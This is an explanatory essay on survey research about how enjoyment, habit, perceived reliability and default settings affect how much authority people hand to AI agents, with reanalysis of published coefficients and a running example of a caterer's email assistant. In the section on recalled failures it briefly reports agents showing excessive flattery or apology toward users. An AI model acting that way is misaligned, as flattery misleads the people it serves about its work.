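# How enjoyment of AI tools affects how much authority people give them

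## What enjoyment, habit, reliability and delegation mean

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment card, to carry out multi-step tasks, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much it may do without asking. Suppose Ruth, a caterer, gets an AI assistant to answer customer enquiries. For the first fortnight she reads every reply before it goes out. She likes the assistant because it is quick and good-humoured, and dealing with her inbox is no longer the worst hour of her day. By the second month she only glances at the drafts before pressing send, and by the third the assistant is sending replies on its own.

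Ruth may have stopped checking because the assistant is pleasant to use, but there are other possible explanations. She may believe it does a better job than she would, or it may actually make few mistakes. Pressing send may have become automatic, or she may be glad to be rid of reading forty drafts a day. It's also possible that the app came with automatic sending switched on and she never changed it.

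These explanations predict different things. If pleasure is the cause, a duller assistant with the same error rate would get her reading again. If reliability is the cause, a run of bad replies would get her reading again. If she is acting from habit, she would keep pressing send in both cases, at least for a while. If she is saving effort, she would check more if checking took two seconds. If the cause is a default setting, the developer could reverse it in the next update. Several of these explanations can be true at once, which is much of why they are hard to tell apart.

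### Enjoying the tool and enjoying the task

Researchers who study technology adoption call the pleasure of using a tool "hedonic motivation" or "perceived enjoyment". *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Thong and Xu, 2012) defines hedonic motivation as "the fun or pleasure derived from using a technology". Its survey model, UTAUT2, explains consumers' use of technology by seven factors, including hedonic motivation and habit.

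Task enjoyment is the pleasure of doing a job oneself, which is different from enjoying the tool. Ruth hates email and loves planning menus. An assistant could do both for her, and she might enjoy using it equally for each. Her enjoyment of the assistant would then make her more likely to hand over the menus, but her enjoyment of planning them would make her less likely to. Researchers can't separate these two kinds of enjoyment if they only ask people whether using AI is fun.

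Some evidence suggests that people delegate less when a task itself appeals to them. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI agent to do. People who worried more that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted the agent to do less. The link was in the expected direction but slight, about 0.08 of a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of worry. Fulfilment also isn't quite the same as enjoyment, since many fulfilling things are unpleasant at the time.

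The distinction matters a lot with an agent, but hardly at all with a phone game, where the tool and the task are the same thing. Someone whose agent works unattended may have less to enjoy, because she has stopped using it in any ordinary sense. Someone who loves the back-and-forth with an assistant has a reason to stay involved.

### Habit, effort and default settings

Habit is the tendency to do something automatically because one has done it often. Venkatesh and colleagues separate it from experience, which they measure as the time since a person first used a technology. Two people with three months' experience can have very different habits, depending on how much they used the technology. Habit also needs a cue. In their example, stepping into a subway car cues a commuter to pull out a phone and check email. For Ruth, the cue is a finished draft with a send button under it.

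Habit is hard to measure. Venkatesh and colleagues asked people how automatic their behaviour felt, but people who act without thinking may not report it accurately. Other researchers count past behaviour instead. However, a log of two hundred approvals looks the same whether the user approved the drafts by reflex or had sensibly concluded that they were fine.

People can save themselves effort without enjoying a tool or thinking well of it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it by hand. A person in that position can save effort by abandoning the agent or by no longer supervising it.

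Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that how far an agent acts without its user is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step by default. So the authority an agent has on somebody's computer may reflect the developer's choices more than the user's feelings.

### From advice to standing access

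Acceptance means using a tool or intending to use it, while delegation means letting a system decide or act on one's behalf. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) write in *Who lets AI take over?* that the two "are not equivalent". For example, someone can use a medical chatbot every day but refuse to let it act as their doctor.

This distinction is easy to lose in practice, as their own questionnaire, answered by 30,994 people in 35 countries, shows. Two of its four statements begin "I would let" and concern having one's child taught by an AI teacher and being diagnosed by an AI doctor. The other two begin "I would use" and concern a chatbot for a minor mental health challenge and a companion for day-to-day tasks. People were readier to agree to the "use" statements, perhaps because less is at stake in them, or perhaps because they are really about acceptance.

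*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more strictly, requiring that it also transfer responsibility and accountability and specify each party's role. Everyday delegation rarely meets this definition. For example, if the assistant promises a customer a date that Ruth has already sold, the customer will blame Ruth.

Authority is what a system may do without asking, including which data, accounts and money it may use. It comes in degrees, which can be pictured as rungs on a ladder.

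| Rung | What the assistant may do with Ruth's email | Where Ruth can still catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggest what a reply should cover | While she writes the reply |
| Drafts | Write a reply for her to edit and send | When she reads the draft |
| Actions with approval | Send the reply once she taps "approve" | At the tap, if she reads first |
| Actions without approval | Send replies unprompted | Afterwards, in the sent folder |
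| Standing access to accounts | Use her email, calendar and card at any hour, for any task | Afterwards, if she knows where to look |

Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels of driving automation, to a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues. Feng's levels are named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the logs and hit an off-switch.

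The top of the ladder combines which tools an agent has with how closely anyone supervises it, which Feng and colleagues treat separately. An agent that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised all day and do little harm. Another may have a browser, a file system and a bank login but ask for approval before each step. Ruth can extend her assistant's authority by watching it less or by connecting another account, and people may connect an account without thinking of it as trust.

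The official setting also doesn't determine how much authority the agent actually has. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", where a disengaged user approves whatever comes up. In her second month, Ruth's assistant still needed her approval on paper, but in practice it had already moved up a level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places the danger of overreliance, which means accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong, as early as the first level of its autonomy scale, below the level at which AI acts as a consultant.

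### Believed usefulness and measured reliability

In UTAUT2, performance expectancy is the belief that a tool will improve one's results. Older acceptance research called this perceived usefulness. *Technology Acceptance and User Experience* (Hornbæk and Hertzum, 2017) repeats the standard definition, which refers to what a person "believes" a system would do for their job performance. That belief may well be correct, but a questionnaire about it doesn't test whether the tool improves results.

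Ruth could misjudge the assistant's reliability if she relied only on her own experience. Suppose she has read thirty drafts and found nothing wrong. If the assistant gets one reply in twenty wrong, and the errors fall at random, there was still about a one-in-five chance that all thirty would be clean. Once she stops reading the drafts, she can't add to that sample.

People can also fail to recall problems they have had with an agent. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 types of failure on the researchers' list. When the researchers then showed them written scenarios, at least one person had experienced each of the 23 types. Excessive flattery or apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned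 it unprompted.

The same users expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the correlation between how severe people thought a failure was and how easy they thought it would be to notice was −0.61 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The study didn't test whether people actually miss such failures, but if these expectations are even roughly right, a user's impression of an agent leaves out many of its most serious failures. People who had experienced a given failure were also *more* willing to keep delegating than people who only thought it plausible. The study recruited frequent users of agents, which left out anyone whom a failure had driven away, so this finding is only weak evidence against the idea that reliability governs delegation.

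Measured reliability comes from tests or logs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, for example, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one that simulates customer service. They recorded the success rate and ran every task five times to see whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again.

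Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two assistants might each get 80% of Ruth's replies right but differ in consistency. The first always fails on wedding enquiries, which make up a fifth of her emails, and always succeeds on the rest, so its average consistency is 1. The second has an 80% chance of success on every email, so it scores 0.36. Ruth can live with the first assistant because she knows which emails to read, whereas with the second she has to read them all.

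Errors also differ in severity, but a success rate counts a clumsy sentence and a wrong refund alike. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model grade each breach of the rules as low, medium or high in severity. They left the result out of their overall reliability score because a rare disaster would be hard to see in an average of mostly good behaviour. They also checked whether agents coped with rephrased instructions and whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results.

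They found that two years of model releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability, even as accuracy climbed. They used only two benchmarks, and newer models may do better, but the reliability an agent needs will still depend on how much authority it has. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, "yet an unacceptable autonomous system". So even if a user is right that a tool drafts well, that doesn't justify letting it send what it drafts.

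### How to read a survey coefficient

Much of the research on enjoyment uses questionnaires and usually reports the results as path coefficients. Respondents rate, typically on a seven-point scale, how much they agree with a few statements about each factor, such as that the tool is fun, that it is useful, or that using it has become a habit. The researchers combine each person's ratings into one score per factor. Software then finds the weights, called path coefficients, that best predict an outcome, such as the intention to use the tool, from all the factors together.

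If the weight on enjoyment is 0.2, then among people who score the same on every other factor in the model, those who are one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) higher on enjoyment will tend to be 0.2 of a standard deviation higher on intention. Some researchers report scale points instead. Wheeler and colleagues got a coefficient of 0.473 for trust, which means that, with the model's other factors held constant, a respondent who trusted the agent one point more wanted about half a point more automation on a scale from 0 to 4.

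None of this establishes that enjoyment makes people delegate more, mainly because a statistical model can only control for what the researchers measured. Suppose accurate assistants are more enjoyable to use because people dislike fixing mistakes. If the questionnaire omits accuracy, some of its effect on delegation will appear to come from enjoyment. Causation could also run the other way. Ruth may have come to like the assistant because it took over her email.

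Another problem is that the same person answers all the questions, and a cheerful respondent may rate everything highly. Venkatesh and colleagues addressed this by collecting data on use four months after the other answers, and their statistical checks found little sign of the problem. But the later data were still people's own reports of how often they used mobile internet. Hornbæk and Hertzum point out that many studies measure intention instead of use. In their review of 37 papers, they add that most of the studies weren't tied to a particular episode of use, and that the relations between factors are clearer than the reasons for them. To test whether enjoyment causes people to give a tool more authority, researchers need to change how pleasant the tool is without changing its accuracy, and then observe what people let it do.

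### Four questions for each case

Any case, whether it's a survey, an experiment or a product that millions of people use, can be put to the same four questions:

1. What did people enjoy, the tool or the task, and how did anyone measure it?
2. What authority did they hand over, in practice as well as in the settings?
3. What did anyone know about the tool's reliability, as opposed to believing it?
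4. Which of these varied together, and which stayed fixed or went unmeasured?

Ruth's enjoyment, her familiarity with the app and the time it saved her all grew over the same three months, so their effects are hard to separate, and nobody counted the errors. The published studies also have gaps. Venkatesh and colleagues measured enjoyment of mobile internet, which involves no delegation. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability without involving users. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they felt about doing a task and how much of it they would hand over, but the agents were imaginary, so their reliability could not be measured.

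## Surveys of why people adopt technology, from a film website to DeepSeek

Researchers have used questionnaires since the 1980s to find out why people take up new technology, but the early ones asked little about pleasure. Most surveys in this field descend from Fred Davis's technology acceptance model. As Bai and Yang (2025) summarise it in *Exploring the determinants of AIGC usage intention based on the extended AIDUA*, people's intention to adopt a technology depends mainly on how useful and how easy to use they think it is. This is a sensible account of why people adopt tools such as spreadsheets, which few use for fun.

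In 2004 van der Heijden surveyed users of a film website and found that enjoyment and ease of use both predicted their intention to use it better than usefulness did. He concluded that Davis's emphasis on usefulness holds for tools people use to get something done, but not for those they use for pleasure. The survey covered one website at one point in time, and people don't delegate anything to a film website. Still, it gave later researchers a reason to include enjoyment in their models. It left open what happens with technology that people use for both purposes, such as a chatbot that can draft an invoice and then play a word game.

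### Adding fun to the model

Venkatesh and colleagues, who cite van der Heijden's result, built UTAUT2 from UTAUT, a model of how employees accept software at work. UTAUT had four factors: performance expectancy, effort expectancy (how easy the technology is to use), social influence (whether people who matter to the user think she should use it) and facilitating conditions (whether she has the equipment, knowledge and support she needs). Venkatesh and colleagues added hedonic motivation, habit and price value (whether the benefits seem worth the money) for consumers, who choose and pay for their own technology.

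Leaving aside age, gender and experience for a moment, the model comes down to two equations:

Intention = b₁ × performance expectancy + b₂ × effort expectancy + b₃ × social influence + b₄ × facilitating conditions + b₅ × enjoyment + b₆ × price value + b₇ × habit

Use = c₁ × intention + c₂ × facilitating conditions + c₃ × habit

Each b and c is a path coefficient. Enjoyment can affect use only through intention, so its total effect on use is b₅ × c₁. Habit can also affect use directly, so its total effect is c₃ + b₇ × c₁.

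Habit has two paths because psychologists disagree about how it works. One view is that repetition stores an intention ("I check my email on the train"), which a cue brings back. The other is that the cue triggers the action directly, without an intention. Ruth, the caterer who stopped reading her assistant's drafts, might still intend to approve them under the first view, while under the second she presses send because a draft is on the screen.

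Venkatesh and colleagues tested the new model on 1,512 users of mobile internet. It accounted for 74% of the differences between people in their intention to use mobile internet, up from 56% for the old model, and 52% of the differences in actual use, up from 40%. These gains are large, but they can't all be attributed to enjoyment, because the new model also added habit and price value.

Venkatesh and colleagues also expected the weight on enjoyment to vary between people. They expected it to shrink with experience, because part of the fun of a new technology is its novelty. In the equation, this means replacing b₅ with b₅ + b₈ × experience, where b₈ is negative. They expected enjoyment to count most among younger men who had just started using a technology, and habit to count most among older men who had used it for a long time. HKUST (2015), the university of one of the three researchers,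 says the finished model can predict differences between inexperienced and experienced users.

If the same holds for AI assistants, the assistant's good humour would have influenced Ruth most in the first fortnight, when she was still reading every reply. By the third month, when she was letting it send replies itself, habit would have mattered more. Enjoyment could then lead people to start using an assistant but have little to do with why they stop checking it.

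Researchers have often tested UTAUT, but seldom the whole model. *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, by Blut, Chong and colleagues, pooled 25,619 results from 1,935 separate samples, covering 737,112 users. They complain that most researchers drop age, gender and experience from the model and add a variable of their own, so nobody can tell how well the original holds up. Three earlier meta-analyses, of 37, 74 and 162 studies, had not examined any of the factors added in UTAUT2, including enjoyment. Blut and colleagues expected enjoyment to matter less to employees than to consumers, and more in individualistic cultures than in collectivist ones.

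Studies using UTAUT2 often leave out habit too, judging by the title of a review of them, *Use of 'Habit' is Not a Habit in Understanding Individual Technology Adoption*. This is a serious omission for research on enjoyment. People tend to enjoy the tools they use habitually, so in a model without habit, some of habit's influence will look like an effect of enjoyment.

### DeepSeek and 480 students

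A study of a Chinese chatbot includes both factors and publishes enough numbers to check the arithmetic. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Applying UTAUT2 model to investigate acceptance of DeepSeek by Chinese university students*, surveyed 480 students in March and April 2025 about using DeepSeek for academic work. They recruited through courses and student social networks, which probably brought in more AI enthusiasts than a random sample would have. These were the coefficients that matter most here:

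- enjoyment to intention: 0.090, not statistically significant
- performance expectancy to intention: 0.319
- habit to intention: 0.483
- intention to use: 0.689
- habit directly to use: 0.230

The total effects on use follow from the two equations:

- habit: 0.230 + 0.483 × 0.689 = 0.56
- performance expectancy: 0.319 × 0.689 = 0.22
- enjoyment: 0.090 × 0.689 = 0.06

When their other answers were equal, people who scored one standard deviation higher on habit scored 0.56 of a standard deviation higher on use, on average. The same difference in enjoyment was associated with almost no difference in use.

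The students in Xu and Zhang's study enjoyed DeepSeek, although the paper concludes that they treat it mainly as a functional resource and not as a source of enjoyment. On average they rated enjoyment 5.34 out of 7, not far below performance expectancy (5.58) and well above habit (4.55). Students who enjoyed DeepSeek more also tended to have a stronger intention to keep using it. That correlation was 0.739, slightly higher than the 0.706 between performance expectancy and intention. The link between enjoyment and intention nearly disappears only when the model holds the other six factors constant.

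How much of it disappears depends on which factors the model includes. With only two predictors, the coefficient for enjoyment is (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of enjoyment and performance expectancy with intention, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, which was 0.768. That gives (0.739 − 0.706 × 0.768) / (1 − 0.768²), or 0.48. The first two rows below come from this kind of calculation, using the published correlations. They are approximate because the full model also corrects for measurement error.

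| Factors used to predict intention | Enjoyment | Performance expectancy | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and performance expectancy | 0.48 | 0.34 | not included |
| The same two, plus habit | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| All seven, as published | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

A researcher who had asked these students only about enjoyment and usefulness could have reported that enjoyment was the stronger predictor. Adding a few questions about habit halves the coefficient for enjoyment.

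Whether 0.48 or 0.09 better reflects enjoyment's effect depends on how the students formed their habits. If they started using DeepSeek because their courses called for it and grew fond of it later, controlling for habit is right, because it removes an association that enjoyment didn't cause. But if they formed the habit because DeepSeek was fun, controlling for it removes part of enjoyment's effect. As a hypothetical example, if each standard deviation of enjoyment produced 0.3 of a standard deviation of habit, the total effect of enjoyment on use would be 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.56, or about 0.23, roughly the same as the effect of performance expectancy. The students answered everything in one sitting, so their answers can't show whether enjoyment or habit came first.

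The coefficient of 0.090 for enjoyment may also be unreliable because the seven factors in the model overlap so much. The other six predict about four fifths of the variation in enjoyment, so the software has to estimate the effect of enjoyment from the remaining fifth. Overlap of this kind makes coefficients unstable. Effort expectancy and social influence both correlated strongly and positively with intention, at about 0.7, yet both got negative coefficients in the full model. Xu and Zhang offer psychological explanations, such as that students resent outside pressure. They may be right, but sign changes like these are also a common symptom of overlapping predictors.

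### Learning a language and asking about health

A second study of AI in education also rejected the hypothesis that enjoyment drives intention. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Psychological determinants of GenAI adoption for foreign language education*, surveyed 632 people about using AI to learn foreign languages and got a coefficient of 0.037 for enjoyment. The reason seems to differ from that in the DeepSeek study, where other factors could account for most of the link between students' enjoyment and intention. In Wang and Liu's data, enjoyment hardly correlated with intention even before they controlled for anything (0.033).

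The same survey found a negative coefficient for habit, −0.293, whereas the coefficient among the DeepSeek students was strongly positive. Wang and Liu define habit as turning to AI tools without thinking, but their explanation of the result also refers to established study routines that get in the way of new tools. These are nearly opposite, and a respondent with a strong habit of using flashcards might have answered with the flashcards in mind. Wang and Liu's hypotheses are also about DeepSeek, yet they collected answers from 26 October 2024 to 29 January 2025 and date the model's launch to 20 January. For most of that period, people must have been rating an earlier version, another chatbot or something they had only heard of.

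The best evidence that enjoyment does predict intention to use AI comes from health. For *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information*, Matthes, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,990 people in Austria, Denmark, France and Serbia in September 2024. Unlike the student surveys, they matched their samples to each country's population by age, gender and education as far as they could. Enjoyment predicted intention in all four countries, even with performance expectancy and habit in the model. In Austria, it was nearly as strong a predictor as performance expectancy (0.45 against 0.47).

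| Survey | Enjoyment | Performance expectancy | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zhang, students using DeepSeek | 0.090 (not significant) | 0.319 | 0.483 |
| Wang and Liu, language learning | 0.037 (not significant) | 0.123 | −0.293 |
| Matthes and colleagues, health information | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

It is safer to compare the numbers along a row than down a column, because the surveys used different scales and software.

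Experience could explain part of the disagreement. About 60% of the Europeans had never used AI for a health question, so when they agreed that it "could be fun" they were mostly imagining it. Many of the DeepSeek students had already used the tool. This fits UTAUT2, which predicts that enjoyment matters early and then fades. But the language learners were also rating a fairly new technology, and enjoyment made no difference to them. Culture could also matter, since Blut and his co-authors expected enjoyment to count for more in individualistic countries. The task could matter too, because a student with an essay due has less choice about using AI than someone casually looking up a rash. The three surveys differ in all these ways at once.

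None of the three involved much authority. The students and language learners got advice, explanations and drafts, and the people with health questions got information they could take to a doctor or ignore.

### When enjoyment is necessary but not sufficient

One survey asked about something closer to an agent. For *Toward agentic AI*, Hasselwander, Sunio and colleagues surveyed 407 people in the Philippines in July 2025, all of whom had used generative AI before. They described an "AI super assistant" that would schedule meetings, answer messages and make purchases for its user. The assistant was not yet on sale, and OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent shortly afterwards.

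They analysed the answers in two ways, and the results seem contradictory. In an ordinary path model, the total effect of enjoyment on acceptance was only 0.026. In the other analysis, enjoyment was one of four necessary conditions for acceptance, and it had the largest effect of the four.

Both can be true because a necessary condition, which an outcome can't happen without, may not be sufficient to produce that outcome. Most international flights require a passport, but having one doesn't mean someone will fly. Among people who all have passports, having one doesn't help predict who travels. In the same way, a path coefficient can easily miss a requirement that nearly everyone already meets.

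Hasselwander and colleagues looked for necessary conditions by plotting each person's acceptance against their enjoyment. If enjoyment is necessary, the corner of the plot for low enjoyment and high acceptance should be empty. They drew a line along the edge of the empty area and measured that area as a share of the plot. This share, written d, was 0.204 for enjoyment, compared with 0.161 for performance expectancy, 0.160 for novelty and 0.105 for ease of use. By the thresholds they cite, 0.204 is a small effect, since a medium one starts at 0.3.

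The line also gives the minimum enjoyment that went with each level of acceptance, with both measured as a percentage of their range.

| Acceptance | Minimum enjoyment | Minimum performance expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | none | none |
| 60% | 21.5% | 13.6% |
| 80% | 46.5% | 38.3% |
| 100% | 71.4% | 63.0% |

The requirement is weak until acceptance gets high. If the answers spanned the whole five-point scale, 21.5% corresponds to a score of about 1.9, so someone who disagreed that AI was fun could still be moderately willing to have the assistant. Complete willingness required a score of about 3.9, close to "agree".

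An empty corner doesn't prove causation, either. Any strong correlation tends to leave that corner sparse, and so do people who give everything low marks. The questions also overlap. One of the three statements that measured acceptance was "I would feel happy to interact with an AI super assistant", and someone who hates talking to chatbots would be unlikely to agree with that.

The 0.026 is no more reliable. It is the product of three coefficients: people who enjoyed AI expected the assistant to be easier to use (0.271), people who expected it to be easy felt better about it (0.255), and people who felt better about it were more willing to accept it (0.373). The product of three fractions is almost always small. The researchers also included no direct path from enjoyment to acceptance, so the figure leaves out any influence outside this chain. Yet after correction for measurement error,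 the correlation between enjoyment and acceptance was around 0.76, which means that enjoyment alone could account for more than half of the variation in acceptance, while the whole model accounted for a fifth. The researchers compared their chain with a version that had only direct paths, and the chain did better on a statistical test that penalises complexity. A comparison with a model that had both kinds of path would have been more informative.

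The tasks people would hand over were also fairly modest. Asked to pick up to three they would consider delegating, 245 of the 407 respondents chose researching information online and 184 chose translation. Only 69 chose answering or drafting messages, 47 chose recommending or managing investments, and 20 chose making purchases. Some may have left out purchases merely because three other tasks appealed more. Still, a person can be very willing to have a super assistant while expecting to use it for little more than looking things up.

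### Pleasure as relief from effort

Bai and Yang also found the first step in that chain, from enjoyment to ease. People who enjoyed generative AI expected it to take less effort (−0.460), but enjoyment was not significantly linked to how well they expected it to perform. Perhaps a pleasant tool feels easier to use, or perhaps some of what people call enjoyment is the feeling of being spared work.

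Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, studied that feeling directly. At the start of a semester, they asked students at a Chinese university whether solving a difficult assignment with AI gave them "a sense of relief and satisfaction". They also measured need for cognition, or how much a person likes hard thinking. Four weeks later, they asked the students whether they used AI to avoid difficult tasks and whether their use had become a problem, for example by being hard to stop. Of the 580 students who answered the first survey, 452 gave usable answers to both.

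The less students liked hard thinking, the more relief they felt (the coefficient from need for cognition to relief was −0.41). Those who felt more relief were more likely to say a month later that they used AI to avoid effort (0.45), and those who used it to avoid effort reported more problematic use (0.30). Relief was also directly linked to problematic use (0.25). Together, the direct link and the link through avoiding effort come to 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.30, or about 0.39, far larger than the effect of enjoyment on use among the DeepSeek students.

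These surveys measure different outcomes and different kinds of enjoyment. Need for cognition is about as close as any of them come to measuring task enjoyment. Students with a greater need for cognition got less relief from AI and reported fewer problems with it. That is consistent with the survey of American adults, in which people who feared a less fulfilling life wanted to automate less. Enjoying a tool and enjoying a task seem to have opposite effects here.

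The last link in the chain, from avoiding effort to problematic use, was much stronger for some students than for others. Its coefficient was 0.45 for those under high academic stress and 0.15 for those under low stress. It was 0.42 for students who rated themselves poor at judging AI's answers critically and 0.18 for those who rated themselves good at it. Kong and colleagues write that this "AI literacy" neutralises the risk. That is too strong, because the 0.18 coefficient narrowly missed statistical significance, which doesn't show that the effect is zero.

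Surveying students twice, four weeks apart, is better than surveying them once, but the researchers did not ask about avoidance or problematic use in the first survey. Some students may already have been avoiding their hardest assignments by then, and felt relieved because of it. The second survey measured avoidance and problematic use at the same time, so their order is an assumption.

### What the answers leave out

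Habit was the strongest factor among the DeepSeek students, but that doesn't necessarily mean routine matters more than pleasure, because questions about habit can be very close to questions about use. One of the statements in the European health survey was "I automatically turn to generative AI whenever I have questions about my health". Anyone who agrees with that is almost by definition a frequent user. Matthes and colleagues warn that much of the variation in habit in their data may only reflect whether people had used AI for health at all.

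Intention and use were also hard to separate in the DeepSeek study. A standard measure of how far two sets of questions overlap came to 0.933 for them, above the usual limit of 0.9. Students reported how often they used DeepSeek in the same questionnaire that asked whether they intended to use it. The coefficient of 0.689 between intention and use, on which all the total effects depend, may therefore partly reflect students' tendency to answer consistently. Students who agreed with one of the questionnaire's 32 statements also tended to agree with the rest, whether it was about fun, price or support, almost as if all the statements measured the same thing. Xu and Zhang tested for this kind of bias and judged that it was unlikely to have distorted their results much. Logs of students' actual use of DeepSeek would have been a better check.

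Above all, none of these surveys tested whether the AI gave good answers. If DeepSeek was better at mathematics than at finding references, mathematicians would probably have enjoyed and used it more than historians did, for a reason the questionnaire didn't cover.

One of the four statements about risk in the Philippine survey covered doubts about reliability. People who saw more risk objected more to the assistant (0.382), but perceived risk had little to do with their willingness to accept it, so many respondents apparently wanted the assistant despite their worries.

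In the health survey, Matthes and colleagues also asked people how well they could find, understand and judge health information. Their answers had no significant relation to their intention to use AI for health information in any of the four countries, so people who would struggle to spot a wrong answer were about as likely to want to use it as people who wouldn't. For that reason, the researchers call for safeguards against misinformation. They also recommend that campaigns to promote AI for health emphasise how enjoyable it is.

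## Surveys of what people would let an AI agent do

Before there were AI agents, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked people which tasks they would hand to AI. In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, participants rated tasks from 1 ("Human only") to 4 ("AI only"). They wanted humans to stay in control of the vast majority of tasks, though they were open to some help. They also agreed with each other very little, as their answers about their own lives scored 0.063 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the most disputed tasks were cleaning one's house and breaking up with one's partner.

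"Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do" (Lubars and Tan, 2019) presents a framework with four factors: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Enjoyment of the task could fit under motivation, but enjoyment of the AI doesn't clearly fit any of the four. Most later surveys of delegation also leave it out.

### What 289 Americans would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, ranging from packing a suitcase to coping with emotional distress. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which gives 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it. The possible answers were "none" (0), "a little" (1), "a moderate amount" (2), "a lot" (3) and "the entire amount" (4).

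People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of ratings and "none" in 16%. The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health (1.51). Personal finance had a middling average of 2.07, but people were divided, with 17% of ratings at "the entire amount" and 19% at "none". The respondents already used AI, more than half of them daily, so the general public would probably give it less authority.

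A high score doesn't necessarily mean that people would give an AI much authority. One of the communication scenarios was drafting messages, and Ruth, the caterer, might want her assistant to do "the entire amount" of the drafting but not send any of the replies. Most of the finance scenarios involved analysing or tracking money, not spending it. Each scenario got fewer than 60 ratings on average, so the researchers didn't compare individual tasks. The travel score could therefore mean that people wanted an agent to book their flights or to write their packing lists.

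The researchers also asked people how they would want the AI to do the task, and got 2,156 usable answers. About two thirds described some kind of help or collaboration, about half described the AI doing the task itself, and a quarter described both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and present it as a recurring preference. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. The others may have taken that right for granted or not thought about it. If people seldom think about approval until someone asks, the developer's default will often determine whether the AI seeks it.

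### What the numbers mean on a scale from 0 to 4

The main model uses all the factors together to predict how much automation people wanted. Most questions had five possible answers, so multiplying a coefficient by four gives the predicted difference between people who gave the lowest answer and people who gave the highest.

| Factor | Coefficient | Lowest to highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent to do this task | 0.473 | +1.89 |
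| Wanting the AI to take the lead in a team | 0.200 | +0.80 |
| Having used AI for this task before (yes or no) | 0.164 | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money | 0.074 | +0.30 |
| Worry about a less exciting or fulfilling life | −0.077 | −0.31 |
| General attitude to AI | 0.028 (not significant) | +0.11 |
| Privacy concern | 0.003 (not significant) | +0.01 |

People who trusted the agent completely wanted almost two steps more automation than people who didn't trust it at all, which is nearly the distance from "a little" to "a lot". People who had already used AI for the task wanted about a sixth of a step more than those who hadn't, equivalent to one person in six moving up by one answer. People who were extremely worried about fulfilment wanted about a third of a step less than people who weren't worried, roughly the gap between the averages for travel and for household tasks.

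Trust explains less than half of why people wanted less automation for mental health than for travel. On a five-point scale, they trusted AI 0.83 points less with mental health. Each extra point of trust went with wanting 0.473 points more automation, so the difference in trust accounts for about 0.39 of the 0.89-point gap in desired automation. The rest must come from something else, such as a feeling that a person ought to do this work.

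The coefficient for trust may also be too high, because the questions about trust and delegation were so similar. One asked how much people trusted an AI agent to complete the task for them, and the other asked how much of the task they wanted AI to do. Both had the same middle three answers ("a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot"). A respondent moving quickly through nine scenarios could easily give matching answers without thinking much about what trust means.

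The researchers didn't ask whether people enjoyed using AI, but they did ask those who had done a task before how they felt about doing it, from "very negative" to "very positive". This is the survey's most direct measure of task enjoyment, but it isn't listed among the main model's predictors. People could also pick "I enjoy doing this task myself" as a reason for wanting little or no automation, although the paper doesn't report how many did. Those who wanted a lot of automation chose from a different list of reasons, which included tedium, stress and freeing up time, but not that an agent would be pleasant to use.

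The survey's main evidence on task enjoyment is therefore the coefficient for fulfilment, which is weak evidence. A 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, summarised by Wheeler and colleagues, found that for nearly half of 844 work tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. Workers who like their work might answer this way, but so might workers who want to keep their jobs.

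### AI doctors and teachers in 35 countries

The survey by Yankouskaya and colleagues is far larger, with 30,994 people, and covers roles instead of tasks. The table gives the share of people who agreed to each role, averaged across countries. It also compares people one standard deviation above the average on a predictor with people one standard deviation below it.

| Role for AI | Willing | Difference with trust in online information | Largest difference with mood |
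|---|---|---|---|
| Companion for day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 8.8 points | close to 0 |
| Mental health adviser | 60.6% | 20.1 points | 5.5 points (anxiety) |
| Child's teacher | 49.8% | 23.4 points | 8.2 points (life satisfaction) |
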